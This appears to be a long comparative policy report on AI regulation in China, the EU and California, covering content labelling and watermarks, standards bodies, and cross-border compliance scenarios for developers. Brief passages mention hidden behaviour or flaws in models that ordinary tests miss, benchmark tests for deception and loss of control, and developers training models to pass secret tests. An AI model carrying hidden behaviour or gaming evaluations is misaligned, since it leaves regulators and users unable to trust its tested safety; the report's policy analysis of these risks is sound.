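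Under the August version, an AI service with more than a million monthly users had to embed a hidden mark in every image, video and audio file it made, and let users add a visible one. SB 1000 extends the law to smaller services by removing the user threshold, and deletes the visible option. The legislature explains in the text of the law on CalMatters (2026) that conflicting visible and hidden information harms trust in both the content and the people it depicts. For example, a photograph might carry a visible "AI-generated" label while its metadata records only a small edit. However, the legislature could have required the two to match, and deleting the visible option takes away a possible warning for viewers who never check metadata.

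The service that made the mayor's video must therefore embed a mark in it that gives the service's name, the version of its system, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the content. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as technically feasible. The service must also offer the public a free tool that reads the mark, or direct users to a suitable tool from someone else. This law does not require the production company to tell viewers anything.

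The platform's duties begin on 1 January 2027 under a companion law, AB 2713, also reproduced by CalMatters (2026). Platforms with more than two million monthly users must then check for hidden marks that follow widely adopted standards, show users whether AI made or substantially altered the content, and let them inspect the details. They may not knowingly remove the marks. In December 2026, a viewer in California might see no notice on the mayor's video unless they copied it into the verification tool.

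California requires no visible notice from the creator, so it needs no exception for satire or editorial review. AI-generated text needs no mark. The law exempts video games whose content doesn't come from users and, until 2029, systems designed mainly to assist people with disabilities. SB 1000 ended an earlier exemption for films, television and streaming (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). Cropping, resizing and similar small edits do not trigger the duty to mark.

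The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A service that ignored one duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million.

No federal law sets a general duty to label AI-generated content. Morgan Lewis described federal efforts in August as still in their early stages.

| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | AI service | AI service | AI service |
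| Visible notice | AI service, uploader and platform | Deployer, for deepfakes and some text | Platform, from January 2027 |
| Who must look for the mark | Platform | Nobody under Article 50 | Platform, from January 2027 |
| AI-generated text | Covered | Hidden mark; visible label for some public-interest text | Not covered |
| Satire and art | No exception | Lighter disclosure if evident | No duty on the creator |
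| Editorial review | No exception | Exempts public-interest text from the visible label | No duty on the creator |

### Signing up and complying

The EU has the clearest figures on how many organisations promise to follow its labelling rules. The Commission's first list, in early August, named more than 180 organisations. By 18 November the total was 266 (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 had signed the section for deployers, including 56 that had signed both.

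The providers that signed include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta also signed, although it had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. It may find this code easier to accept because the subject is much narrower. xAI and the image generator Midjourney are not on the list.

These numbers are a better measure of companies' willingness to follow the code than of its results. About half of the signatories in July were small, new companies, and many of those on the deployers' list are advertising agencies, consultancies and local news sites. A single large video service can produce more synthetic content than all of them together. A company can also sign the code and then mark its output badly.

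Researchers could test how well labelling works by generating a hundred videos on each major service, posting them on each platform and downloading them again. They could then count how many still had readable metadata, how many still had a detectable watermark and how many had a visible notice. California's free verification tools should make such an audit much easier. The audit would be particularly useful because neither Article 50 nor SB 1000 sets a minimum share of marks that must survive. Both require marks to be robust only as far as this is technically feasible, so a company whose watermark fails could argue that nobody could have done better, and published test results would make that argument easier to check.

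### Deception, consumer choice and tracing

All three governments want to prevent deception. The EU's stated aims are to reduce deception and manipulation and to protect the "integrity of the information ecosystem". In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000, lists pornographic deepfakes, scams and political disinformation among the harms. In China, Global Times' *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled* reports that the CAC pointed to false information and damage to the online environment, while a legal scholar hoped that labels would also deter academic dishonesty.

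California relies more on the consumer's own judgement. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942, said that "the goal isn't to tell people what to believe" but to help them decide whom to trust (*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from his office). In keeping with that goal, the law lets people look up where a video came from. It is less suited to protecting someone who scrolls past a video and has no reason to check it.

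Chinese policy aims more at controlling what spreads. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes a shift from reviewing content after publication to building controls into its generation. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, says in the same article that the purpose is to stop false and harmful information as far as possible without disturbing users.

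The regimes differ most on tracing. China's metadata identifies the AI service, the platform and the individual file. Because services also have to verify their users' real names, officials could probably trace the file's reference number to a person. That would help the police find whoever faked the mayor's speech, but it would equally help them find someone who mocked an official. California's marks identify the system that made the video, and the verification tool must not reveal personal information without that person's express consent. This protects anonymous critics but makes fraudsters harder to identify.

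The European and Californian rules on hidden marks are similar in substance. In a statement from Becker's office, the three academics who chaired the EU working group on marking said SB 942 had played an "instrumental role" in their work. The statement came before SB 1000 rewrote that law, but SB 1000 kept the hidden mark, the part the two systems share.

### Whether labels can work if bad actors avoid them

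The usual objection to labels is that honest people will use them and fraudsters won't. For example, someone who fakes a mayor's speech to cause a panic won't label it as AI-generated. The objection is strongest against rules that rely on the person who posts the content to label it, such as the EU's duty on deployers.

The objection that fraudsters won't label their fakes is weaker when the AI service adds marks automatically, because the fraudster then has to remove them. Many people who make fakes lack the skill or patience to remove a good watermark. But a screenshot removes metadata, so the benefit depends heavily on whether services also use watermarks.

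Open-weight models are a much bigger problem, because anyone who runs one on their own computer can switch the marking off. California requires a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks to end the licence or send a warning within 72 hours. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it. From January 2027, the state also bars websites from knowingly offering downloads of models that fail to mark their output. But providers have no duty to monitor their licensees, and none of these rules removes the copies that people already have.

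Only the Chinese rules require platforms to act when a file has no mark and the uploader says nothing. This answers the objection most directly, but it relies on software to detect likely AI content from traces in the picture or sound. A false alarm could discredit a genuine recording, such as a video of police violence, and officials or their supporters would have reason to welcome the mistake.

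Even labels that work well could mislead people, because viewers who get used to seeing a notice on synthetic videos may trust an unmarked fake more than they would have before. AI also accounts for very little of the content flagged as misleading on social media, so even perfect labels would leave most misleading posts unlabeled.

From 2028, California will also require makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in the state to let users mark genuine recordings. A fraudster can't defeat this system simply by leaving the mark off a fake. A news organisation could show that its footage of a mayor came from a camera, and viewers could ask why a competing video had no such record. However, someone could still get a fake marked as genuine by using one of these cameras to film a screen playing it.

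## Technical standards: who writes them and what following them earns

A law can require a company to "assess" a risk without defining what counts as an assessment. Suppose two laboratories check whether the same model can break into computers. One asks it 50 questions in a chat window, while the other gives it hacking tools, a copy of a real network and eight hours. Both have assessed the risk, but only the second is likely to find out what the model can do. A technical standard can remove this ambiguity by specifying the tools, the time, the number of attempts and how to record the results.

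Legislators often leave technical details out of laws on purpose. *Standard Setting*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the EU's AI Act refers to state-of-the-art methods without describing them, because legislators expected technical experts to fill in the details and update them as methods improve.

Even a fairly detailed code can need further explanation. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks it independently. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a whole report on how to interpret this one commitment, and it ends with a checklist.

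### How a European standard gains legal force

The AI Act takes its method from EU product safety law rather than data protection law, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out. Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards.

The process begins when the European Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardisation and for electrotechnical standardisation. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21. Its experts come from industry, civil society and universities, and join through their national standards bodies. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow the committee's work. They advise on the law and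 comment on drafts, but have no vote and write none of the text.

When the committee finishes a standard, the European Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only a cited standard carries a "presumption of conformity", which means the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

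For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants might follow a cited standard on data quality. An authority that suspected the data was biased would then have to prove that the company had broken the law. A competitor could ignore the standard and still sell its product, but would have to justify its own method. The presumption would not cover subjects outside the standard, such as human oversight.

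### The delay and the AI Omnibus

The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023 and revised its request in 2025. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure.

The drafts fell behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The two bodies also cut the number of stages before publication, according to the law firm CMS, and several committee members warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because agreement among many interests is a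 large part of the justification for giving a privately written text legal effect.

The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for a quality management system, which covers how a company controls and documents the development and maintenance of its AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

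That was too late for the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force six days before that date and postponed them. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The two main reasons the Omnibus gives are that the standards and other guidance were late and that member states were late in setting up their authorities.

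The postponement spared companies from designing their own procedures and then rebuilding them when the standards arrived. But it also meant that a delay in privately run committees helped push back a public law, and job applicants must wait 16 months longer for its protection. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if more standards are late. The Omnibus also adds to the standards bodies' work by requiring the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and other product laws.

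### General-purpose models still have no standard

The postponement did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which the AI Office has enforced since 2 August 2026 without any harmonised standard. Under the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a cited standard would give providers of these models the same presumption. But the Commission has put off starting work on such standards because it wants to test the Code of Practice first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

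Providers can rely on the code in the meantime, but they get less from it than from a standard. The Omnibus states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so following the code doesn't formally shift the burden of proof to the Commission.

The Commission has good reason to wait before requesting a standard for testing frontier models. JTC 21 took about three years to publish its first standard after the Commission's first request. At that pace, a standard requested today would appear at the end of 2029, and its methods could be out of date by then. The Commission can also learn from the code which tests are useful before a committee writes them into a standard.

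The wait for a harmonised standard disadvantages companies that reject the code, among others. A standard would give Meta and the Chinese developers a recognised way to comply without signing the code, and would let the AI Office assess signatories and non-signatories by the same measure.

### The complaint about who writes EU standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the minutes of their meetings. The group argued that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the public should be able to see who writes them.

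The Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the results. But it described standardisation as a private activity, "market driven and consensus-based", and said it held no documents showing which organisations the experts worked for. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, she announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

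The Commission has a practical reason to want companies on the committee, because their engineers know what a product can do and which tests are feasible, but this doesn't justify keeping the engineers' employers secret. Secrecy will matter more if the Commission requests standards for frontier models, because a large share of the people who have tested them work for the developers.

### NIST, CAISI and standards that companies choose

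In the United States, the main federal guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions: assigning responsibility for risks ("govern"), identifying who could be harmed and how ("map"), testing for those harms ("measure") and acting on the results ("manage"). Sheehan and Singer class the framework as nonregulatory guidance. It sets no pass marks, so a company can follow all of it and still decide how much risk to accept.

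The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models and safeguards under voluntary arrangements with developers, as it did with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. If CAISI used the same tests repeatedly, developers would probably start running them in advance, and the tests would become a standard in practice. That can only happen with tests developers can see. The benchmark used to decide which models enter the federal review of hacking abilities is classified, so outsiders cannot adopt or check it.

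California's SB 53 gives standards force indirectly. One of the ten topics in a safety framework under the law is how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 does not name a standard or presume that a company following one complies. But a large developer that promised in its published framework to use a particular NIST method would have to keep that promise.

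The White House Accord leaves even more to the companies. Each of the six signatories is to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls, which suggests that each will write its own. An auditor could check whether a company meets its own standards, but six clean audits would not show that the six companies are equally careful. Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI would license auditors and could use that role to make their methods more uniform.

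### How a recommended standard becomes compulsory in China

China's national standards are either mandatory or recommended. The standard for testing chatbots before filing is only recommended, but a company can hardly avoid it if it wants to open a chatbot to the public.

China's binding rules require a security assessment, and the Chinese standard describes how to do one. A company that used a different method would have to convince CAC officials before it could launch its product. In the EU, by contrast, a company that rejects a harmonised standard can usually launch first and defend its method if an authority asks. The Chinese standard also offers less protection than a harmonised standard, because a company that passes every test has no legal presumption of compliance to rely on if officials still object.

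China's regulator is also much closer to the drafting of standards than the EU's. TC260, which writes China's standards, sits under the CAC, whereas CEN and CENELEC are independent of the Commission. Companies still take part in China, and Sheehan and Singer found that Alibaba and Huawei contributed to TC260's second safety framework.

On 20 March 2026, TC260 set up an AI safety working group, WG9. Before then, a group that also handled subjects such as quantum computing had done most of TC260's AI safety work. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. According to AI Safety in China, its vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a state security testing centre and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry.

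In April TC260 published its drafting priorities for the year, which included agents, safety guardrails, human-like AI services and a system for grading the risks of AI applications. The grading system is an example of guidance moving towards regulation. TC260 proposed it in its September 2025 framework, with grades based on how capable an AI system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Ten days later, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that by May WG9 was discussing 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 350 representatives.

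These standards could eventually fill the largest gap in the filing tests, which hardly examine what a model can do. They could draw on CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests it runs on Chinese models. In February CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to the benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these topics. Such tests would become compulsory in practice only if the CAC applied them to filings.

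| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main author | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | NIST; developers for their own frameworks | TC260, under the CAC |
| Formal status | Voluntary | Voluntary | Mandatory (GB) or recommended (GB/T) |
| What a company gains by following a standard | Presumption of compliance, once the Commission has cited the standard | No presumption under SB 53 or the Accord | A better chance of passing the CAC's review |
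| Standard for severe risks of frontier models | None; the code serves instead | None that binds developers | None in the filing tests; WG9 is drafting standards on agents and guardrails |

### International standards and the case of ISO/IEC 42001

Companies that work in all three places would prefer one standard to three. The best-known candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI.

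European bodies can adopt international standards in full, and the Commission says it prefers to build on them. But it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the AI Act's rules on quality management because the standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's, so CEN and CENELEC had to write EN 18286. A company certified under the international standard can probably reuse much of its paperwork in Europe, but the certificate does not give the company a presumption of compliance.

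China wants a larger part in writing international standards. In November 2026, its market regulator announced a guideline on generative AI risks, which Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) describes as the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. The proposal may attract wide support, because every government wants to reduce problems such as deepfakes. For the same reason, it would do little to settle the harder disagreements over dangerous capabilities and political content.

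### Whether shared standards could join the regimes

If the three governments agreed on a test of hacking ability, with the same tools, time limit and scoring, a developer would have to run it only once, but the same score could lead to a delayed release in one place and no action in another. Suppose a new model completed 40% of the tasks. In the EU, a developer that had signed the code would compare the score with its own risk tiers and report it to the AI Office. In California, a large developer would compare it with the threshold in its published framework and publish a summary of the result. In China, the score would not affect a filing under the present tests.

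A shared standard can make measurements comparable even where countries' laws differ. Regulators could see whether two developers' safety claims meant the same thing, and a small laboratory would avoid the cost of repeating similar tests. At WG9's first meeting, Zhou proposed going further by exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results.

Mutual recognition requires trust as well as a common method. The AI Office would need to know that a laboratory in Shanghai had used the full version of the model, given it enough time and reported every failure. Chinese officials would need the same assurance about a laboratory in California. Governments also have reasons to keep their best tests secret, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. A standard could avoid part of this problem by specifying the method and letting each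 tester write new tasks.

Cybersecurity would be the easiest place for the regimes to start, because testers can check objectively whether a model has broken into a practice network. Laboratories in Europe, the United States and China could test the same open-weight model separately and compare their scores. If the scores were close, regulators would have grounds to accept some foreign results. Large differences would show that the written method still left too much to the tester's judgment.

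## What the differences mean for developers working across borders

A company that releases a model online can have users in the European Union, the United States and China on the same day. The rules it must follow depend less on where its head office is than on where people can use the model and in what form they get it.

### When the rules apply to a foreign company

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines list the usual ways of doing so, such as an API, a download, a cloud service, a phone app or a copy on a customer's own servers. Releasing a model for free also counts. If a developer uploads its model's weights to a site such as Hugging Face, the developer, not the site, is the provider.

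A developer can also enter the EU market through someone else's product. Suppose an American laboratory sells access to its model to a Brazilian firm, which builds a travel app on it and later offers the app in Spain. The Commission treats the laboratory as a provider on the EU market unless the laboratory has excluded "in a clear and unequivocal way" the use of its model in the EU, including in products meant for the EU. If the Brazilian firm ignores such an exclusion, it becomes the provider and has to document the model, even though it did not train it.

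A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the market, unless the open-source exemption applies. According to the guide *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*, the representative must check that the provider has prepared the required documents, keep copies for ten years and help the AI Office with investigations. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

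The reach of American state law is less certain. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) does not specify where a developer or its users must be, as DLA Piper (2025) also noticed. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws of all three states cover any developer whose models are accessible to users there. Law firms sell compliance advice, which gives them some interest in a broad reading, but the text of SB 53 supports this one. A California court could still hear a case only if the company had a sufficient connection to the state.

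New York's RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests this limit could help the Act survive a claim that it burdens trade between states. The limit excludes few large developers, since almost any popular model has users in New York.

China's generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in China. They cover a foreign developer that opens its chatbot to the public there, but not one whose model weights are merely downloaded by Chinese researchers. Under the measures, the CAC can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

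### An American developer sells a closed model in Europe

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue plans a closed model that will take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice and wants to release the model in the United States and the EU on the same day. Its work would run in this order:

1. Before training, it estimates the compute. The result is 20 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the company has two weeks to notify the Commission, with the figure and the method behind it. It cannot escape the extra duties by promising good safeguards, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.
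2. Within four weeks of notifying, it adopts a safety framework for the EU. It also checks that the framework it publishes for California covers the new model.
3. During training, it begins assessing risks, since the Commission counts a model's life from the start of the main pre-training run. If the company assesses catastrophic risks from its own staff's use of early versions, it sends California a confidential summary, normally every three months. From January 2027 it also sends one to New York.
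4. Before release, it completes its tests and brings in outside evaluators. If the federal government selects the model for its voluntary cyber review, the company can offer up to 30 days of early access.
5. By release day, it publishes a system card and summaries of its training data, gives European customers their documentation and sends the AI Office its model report.
6. After release, it watches for incidents. If one qualified everywhere, New York's 72-hour deadline could expire before the EU's and would certainly expire before California's ordinary 15 days.

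None of these duties forbids something that another requires. The company has more work, but it can do all of it.

If federal officials test the model on their classified benchmark, the company may be unable to share the results with the EU's AI Office. The code lets a company withhold parts of its model report where national security law requires it. The AI Office would then have to judge the model's hacking ability without what might be the best evidence.

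The company also has to describe the model consistently across jurisdictions. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company told the AI Office in confidence that it was unsure about a danger but told Californians that the danger was low, its report to the AI Office could become evidence against it.

A different risk for European customers is that the US government can cut them off, as it did in June 2026. Hogue-Spears advises companies that depend on frontier models to connect a second provider in advance and practise switching to it.

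### A Chinese developer publishes open weights

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and posts the weights on Hugging Face, where Europeans and Americans download them.

In China, a Chinese developer does not have to file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) just to publish it. The developer needs a filing for its own public chatbot, and it registers the technology before export.

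In Europe, the upload counts as placing the model on the market, even though the laboratory gives it away. Because the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the laboratory cannot use the open-source exemption. It should have notified the Commission before training, and it needs a representative, full documentation, a risk assessment and a procedure for reporting incidents.

A smaller model with a sufficiently open licence would need only a copyright policy and a training summary. The Commission does not count a licence as open if it requires additional permission once a product passes a certain number of users. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A laboratory that adopts such a clause to earn money from its biggest users could therefore lose the exemption from the other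 requirements for all users.

In the United States, the three state safety laws would not apply, because the model is below 10²⁶ FLOP. A successor above that threshold could be subject to the full duties if the laboratory belonged to a large group, because SB 53 counts the worldwide revenue of a developer's affiliates. A small research team inside Alibaba, for example, would not count as a small developer. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so this question will come up more often.

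The hardest conflict arises when the AI Office asks a laboratory for technical documents stored in China. If the laboratory refuses, the Commission can fine it. But Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether the AI Office is such a body, so a cautious Chinese lawyer would ask for approval before answering. If approval did not come, the laboratory would have to break one law or the other, and its European representative might have to resign.

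California's SB 53 does not clearly solve the same problem. It allows a developer to redact its published documents to comply with "any federal or state law", but does not mention foreign law. The developer could still redact trade secrets, but information covered by a Chinese secrecy order is not necessarily a trade secret.

The laboratory could instead exclude Europe from its licence. Tencent has done this with several of its Hunyuan models, whose licence expressly excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Europeans can still download the file. The exclusion mainly moves legal responsibility to whoever puts the model into a product for the EU market.

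### The House report on Chinese models in American products

American legislators worry about companies that use Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into three such companies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

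Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. In the parts of the House report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees did not accuse Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor of breaking the law.

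The chairs compare the models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

Smalley (2026) lists the committees' main recommendations in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*. The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and a programme to build American open-weight models. These proposals are not law. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*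 (2026), Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A maker of network equipment may be able to access that equipment remotely, but a model on Airbnb's American servers does not by itself send anything to Alibaba. Alibaba also cannot take back a copy that Airbnb already has, although it could offer the next version on worse terms. The committees' argument about hidden behaviour is stronger, because a model could contain a flaw that ordinary tests miss, though this is hard to rule out for any model, including an American one.

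The House Homeland Security Committee also argues that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. In September, an American developer that competes with Zhipu said publicly that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. NIST, which is more independent, ranked the model first among open-weight models but did not place it level with Mythos. The proposed ban on federal contractors using Chinese models addresses hidden flaws and dependence, but it would not stop criminals from downloading the models and misusing them.

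### A European firm adapts a Chinese model and sells in California

A Dutch firm with 30 employees and €4 million in revenue wants to make audio guides for museums and sell them in the Netherlands and California. It plans to fine-tune a Chinese open-weight model that generates text and speech.

A Dutch firm that fine-tunes an existing model on museum catalogues to make a guide should first read the model's licence. If the licence excludes the EU, the firm becomes the provider of the whole model when it sells the guide in the Netherlands, and it would need a summary of training data it has never seen. If the licence allows use in the EU, the firm is normally just a downstream provider, because the fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original training compute.

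Next, the Dutch firm should find out what the Chinese developer has published. The open-source exemption works against the firm here because an exempt developer owes it no documentation, so its engineers may have to find the model's weaknesses themselves.

When the firm builds the product, EU rules require its system to put a machine-readable mark on the audio it generates. California requires a similar hidden mark, even from a firm this small, so one good marking system could serve both markets.

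California's AB 2013 also requires a summary of the training data. The law covers substantial modifications and applies to the data "used by the developer", so the firm should be able to describe its own catalogues without reconstructing the Chinese training set.

SB 53 probably does not apply to the Dutch firm, even if the Chinese model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning counts toward whether a model is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. The natural reading is that the developer in Hangzhou, not the Dutch firm, used the compute for the original training run.

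The last step is to choose customers. A private museum in Los Angeles can buy the guide. A visitor centre run by the National Park Service could also buy it today, but the House proposal could bar that sale as federal contract work. Even private buyers may start to ask which model the guide uses. A firm that records the base model, its version and its licence can answer immediately and estimate how long it would take to replace the model.

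The Dutch firm depends on information from a supplier that may have no duty to share it and may be barred from doing so under Chinese law. Neither the Dutch firm nor the American company faces contradictory requirements.

### What one set of documents can cover

A large developer can write most of its safety framework once. The EU code also covers the topics that California requires, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, protection of model weights and responsibility within the company. In a 2025 study cited by CSIS, Oxford researchers compared companies' published frameworks with the code's safety chapter and found substantial alignment.

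A developer covered by both states' rules should write its framework to meet New York's wording, which is more demanding. California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A framework that satisfies New York should therefore satisfy California, but a vague one written for California might not satisfy New York. Morrison Foerster advises companies to check this before they reuse an existing document.

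| Material | American states | EU code | China's filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Same core, with manipulation added | Not required |
| Tests for severe risks | Summary in the system card | Full results in the model report | No pass mark |
| Tests of political content | None | None | Compulsory in practice |
| Training data | Public summary in California | Public summary on the AI Office's template | Sample checks by people and software |
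| Keeping records | Five years for redacted text | At least ten years | Separate rules for each service |

A safety framework that satisfies California law can need additions for the EU. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. California law allows this, but as a signatory of the EU code, OpenAI must still assess harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, which brought its public framework closer to the EU code's list of risks.

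Large developers also have a legal reason not to publish everything in one document, because California could enforce any European commitment they copied into their California frameworks. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company can have honest reasons for separating the two, since its voluntary policy may contain ambitions it cannot guarantee, but readers then have to work out which promises a court could enforce.

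China's content tests have almost no use elsewhere. American and European customers would see many of the refusals these tests require as defects. A developer can add a filter or train a separate version for China, but the question banks, keyword lists and test results will not help it satisfy the EU's AI Office.

### What companies have done so far

Most leading American developers use one safety framework for all their markets and add local documents where required. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three US state laws as a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers operate their models in those states and everywhere else.

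Some companies have instead delayed or withheld products in Europe. Google postponed the launch of its Bard chatbot there in June 2023 after Ireland's data protection authority said it had not received enough information, then launched it a month later. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

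Data protection law was the main obstacle in both cases, although critics of the AI Act often cite such examples. Meta was concerned about whether it could train on Europeans' data. Still, the cases show that a large company will leave out a rich market of 450 million people if it finds the rules too uncertain.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 only partly withdrew the multimodal models from the EU. It denied rights in them to people and companies based there, but let Europeans use finished products that contained them. Under the Commission's later guidelines, that would probably not count as a clear exclusion, because an exclusion must also cover products that contain the model. Meta would therefore have kept its duties as a provider while losing European developers.

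American developers mostly stay out of China. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve. Hogue-Spears believes American companies would refuse to carry out China's duties on political content. This is plausible, but Anthropic gave national security as its reason, and the US government would also object to some sales. The filing system is therefore only one of several obstacles, and removing it might not bring these companies back.

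### Whether the strictest large market sets the rule

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies following the EU's stricter rules worldwide because doing so costs less than running two systems. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects the strictest common standard among the American states to have a similar effect on frontier developers.

The theory works well for anything a developer does only once. Because a developer trains a model once, removing European newspapers that have opted out of text mining means Americans also get a model trained without them. The developer also cannot easily protect the model's weights from theft in Europe while leaving an identical copy exposed in Texas. If outside evaluators test a model to meet EU rules, the company has the results wherever it sells. DeepSeek's new risk policy, which resembles the EU's list, may be another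 example.

China is the clearest example of a large market whose strict rules have not spread abroad. It has one of the largest markets in the world and the strictest check before a chatbot opens to the public, yet no Western developer applies China's political content rules to users in the European Union or the United States. Companies can filter answers by country at little cost, and customers elsewhere would be angry if China's rules applied to them too.

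History is also evidence against a simple Brussels effect. As CSIS points out, the first influential document on frontier models was President Biden's 2023 order, not a European law. Europe's safety chapter resembles the Californian law partly because both drew on what leading developers were already doing. A company that follows the code worldwide may therefore be continuing its old practice.

The claim is therefore about half right. Developers tend to follow a strict market's rules everywhere for training, security and testing, because a second version would be expensive. They are much less likely to do so for labels, filters and public documents, which they can change from one country to the next. If complying costs more than the market is worth, a company can leave, as Meta did with one family of models.

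### Who pays for the differences

Technology companies often say that conflicting rules hurt small firms most. The published cost figures come from organisations with a stake in the debate, and most cover draft versions of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software.

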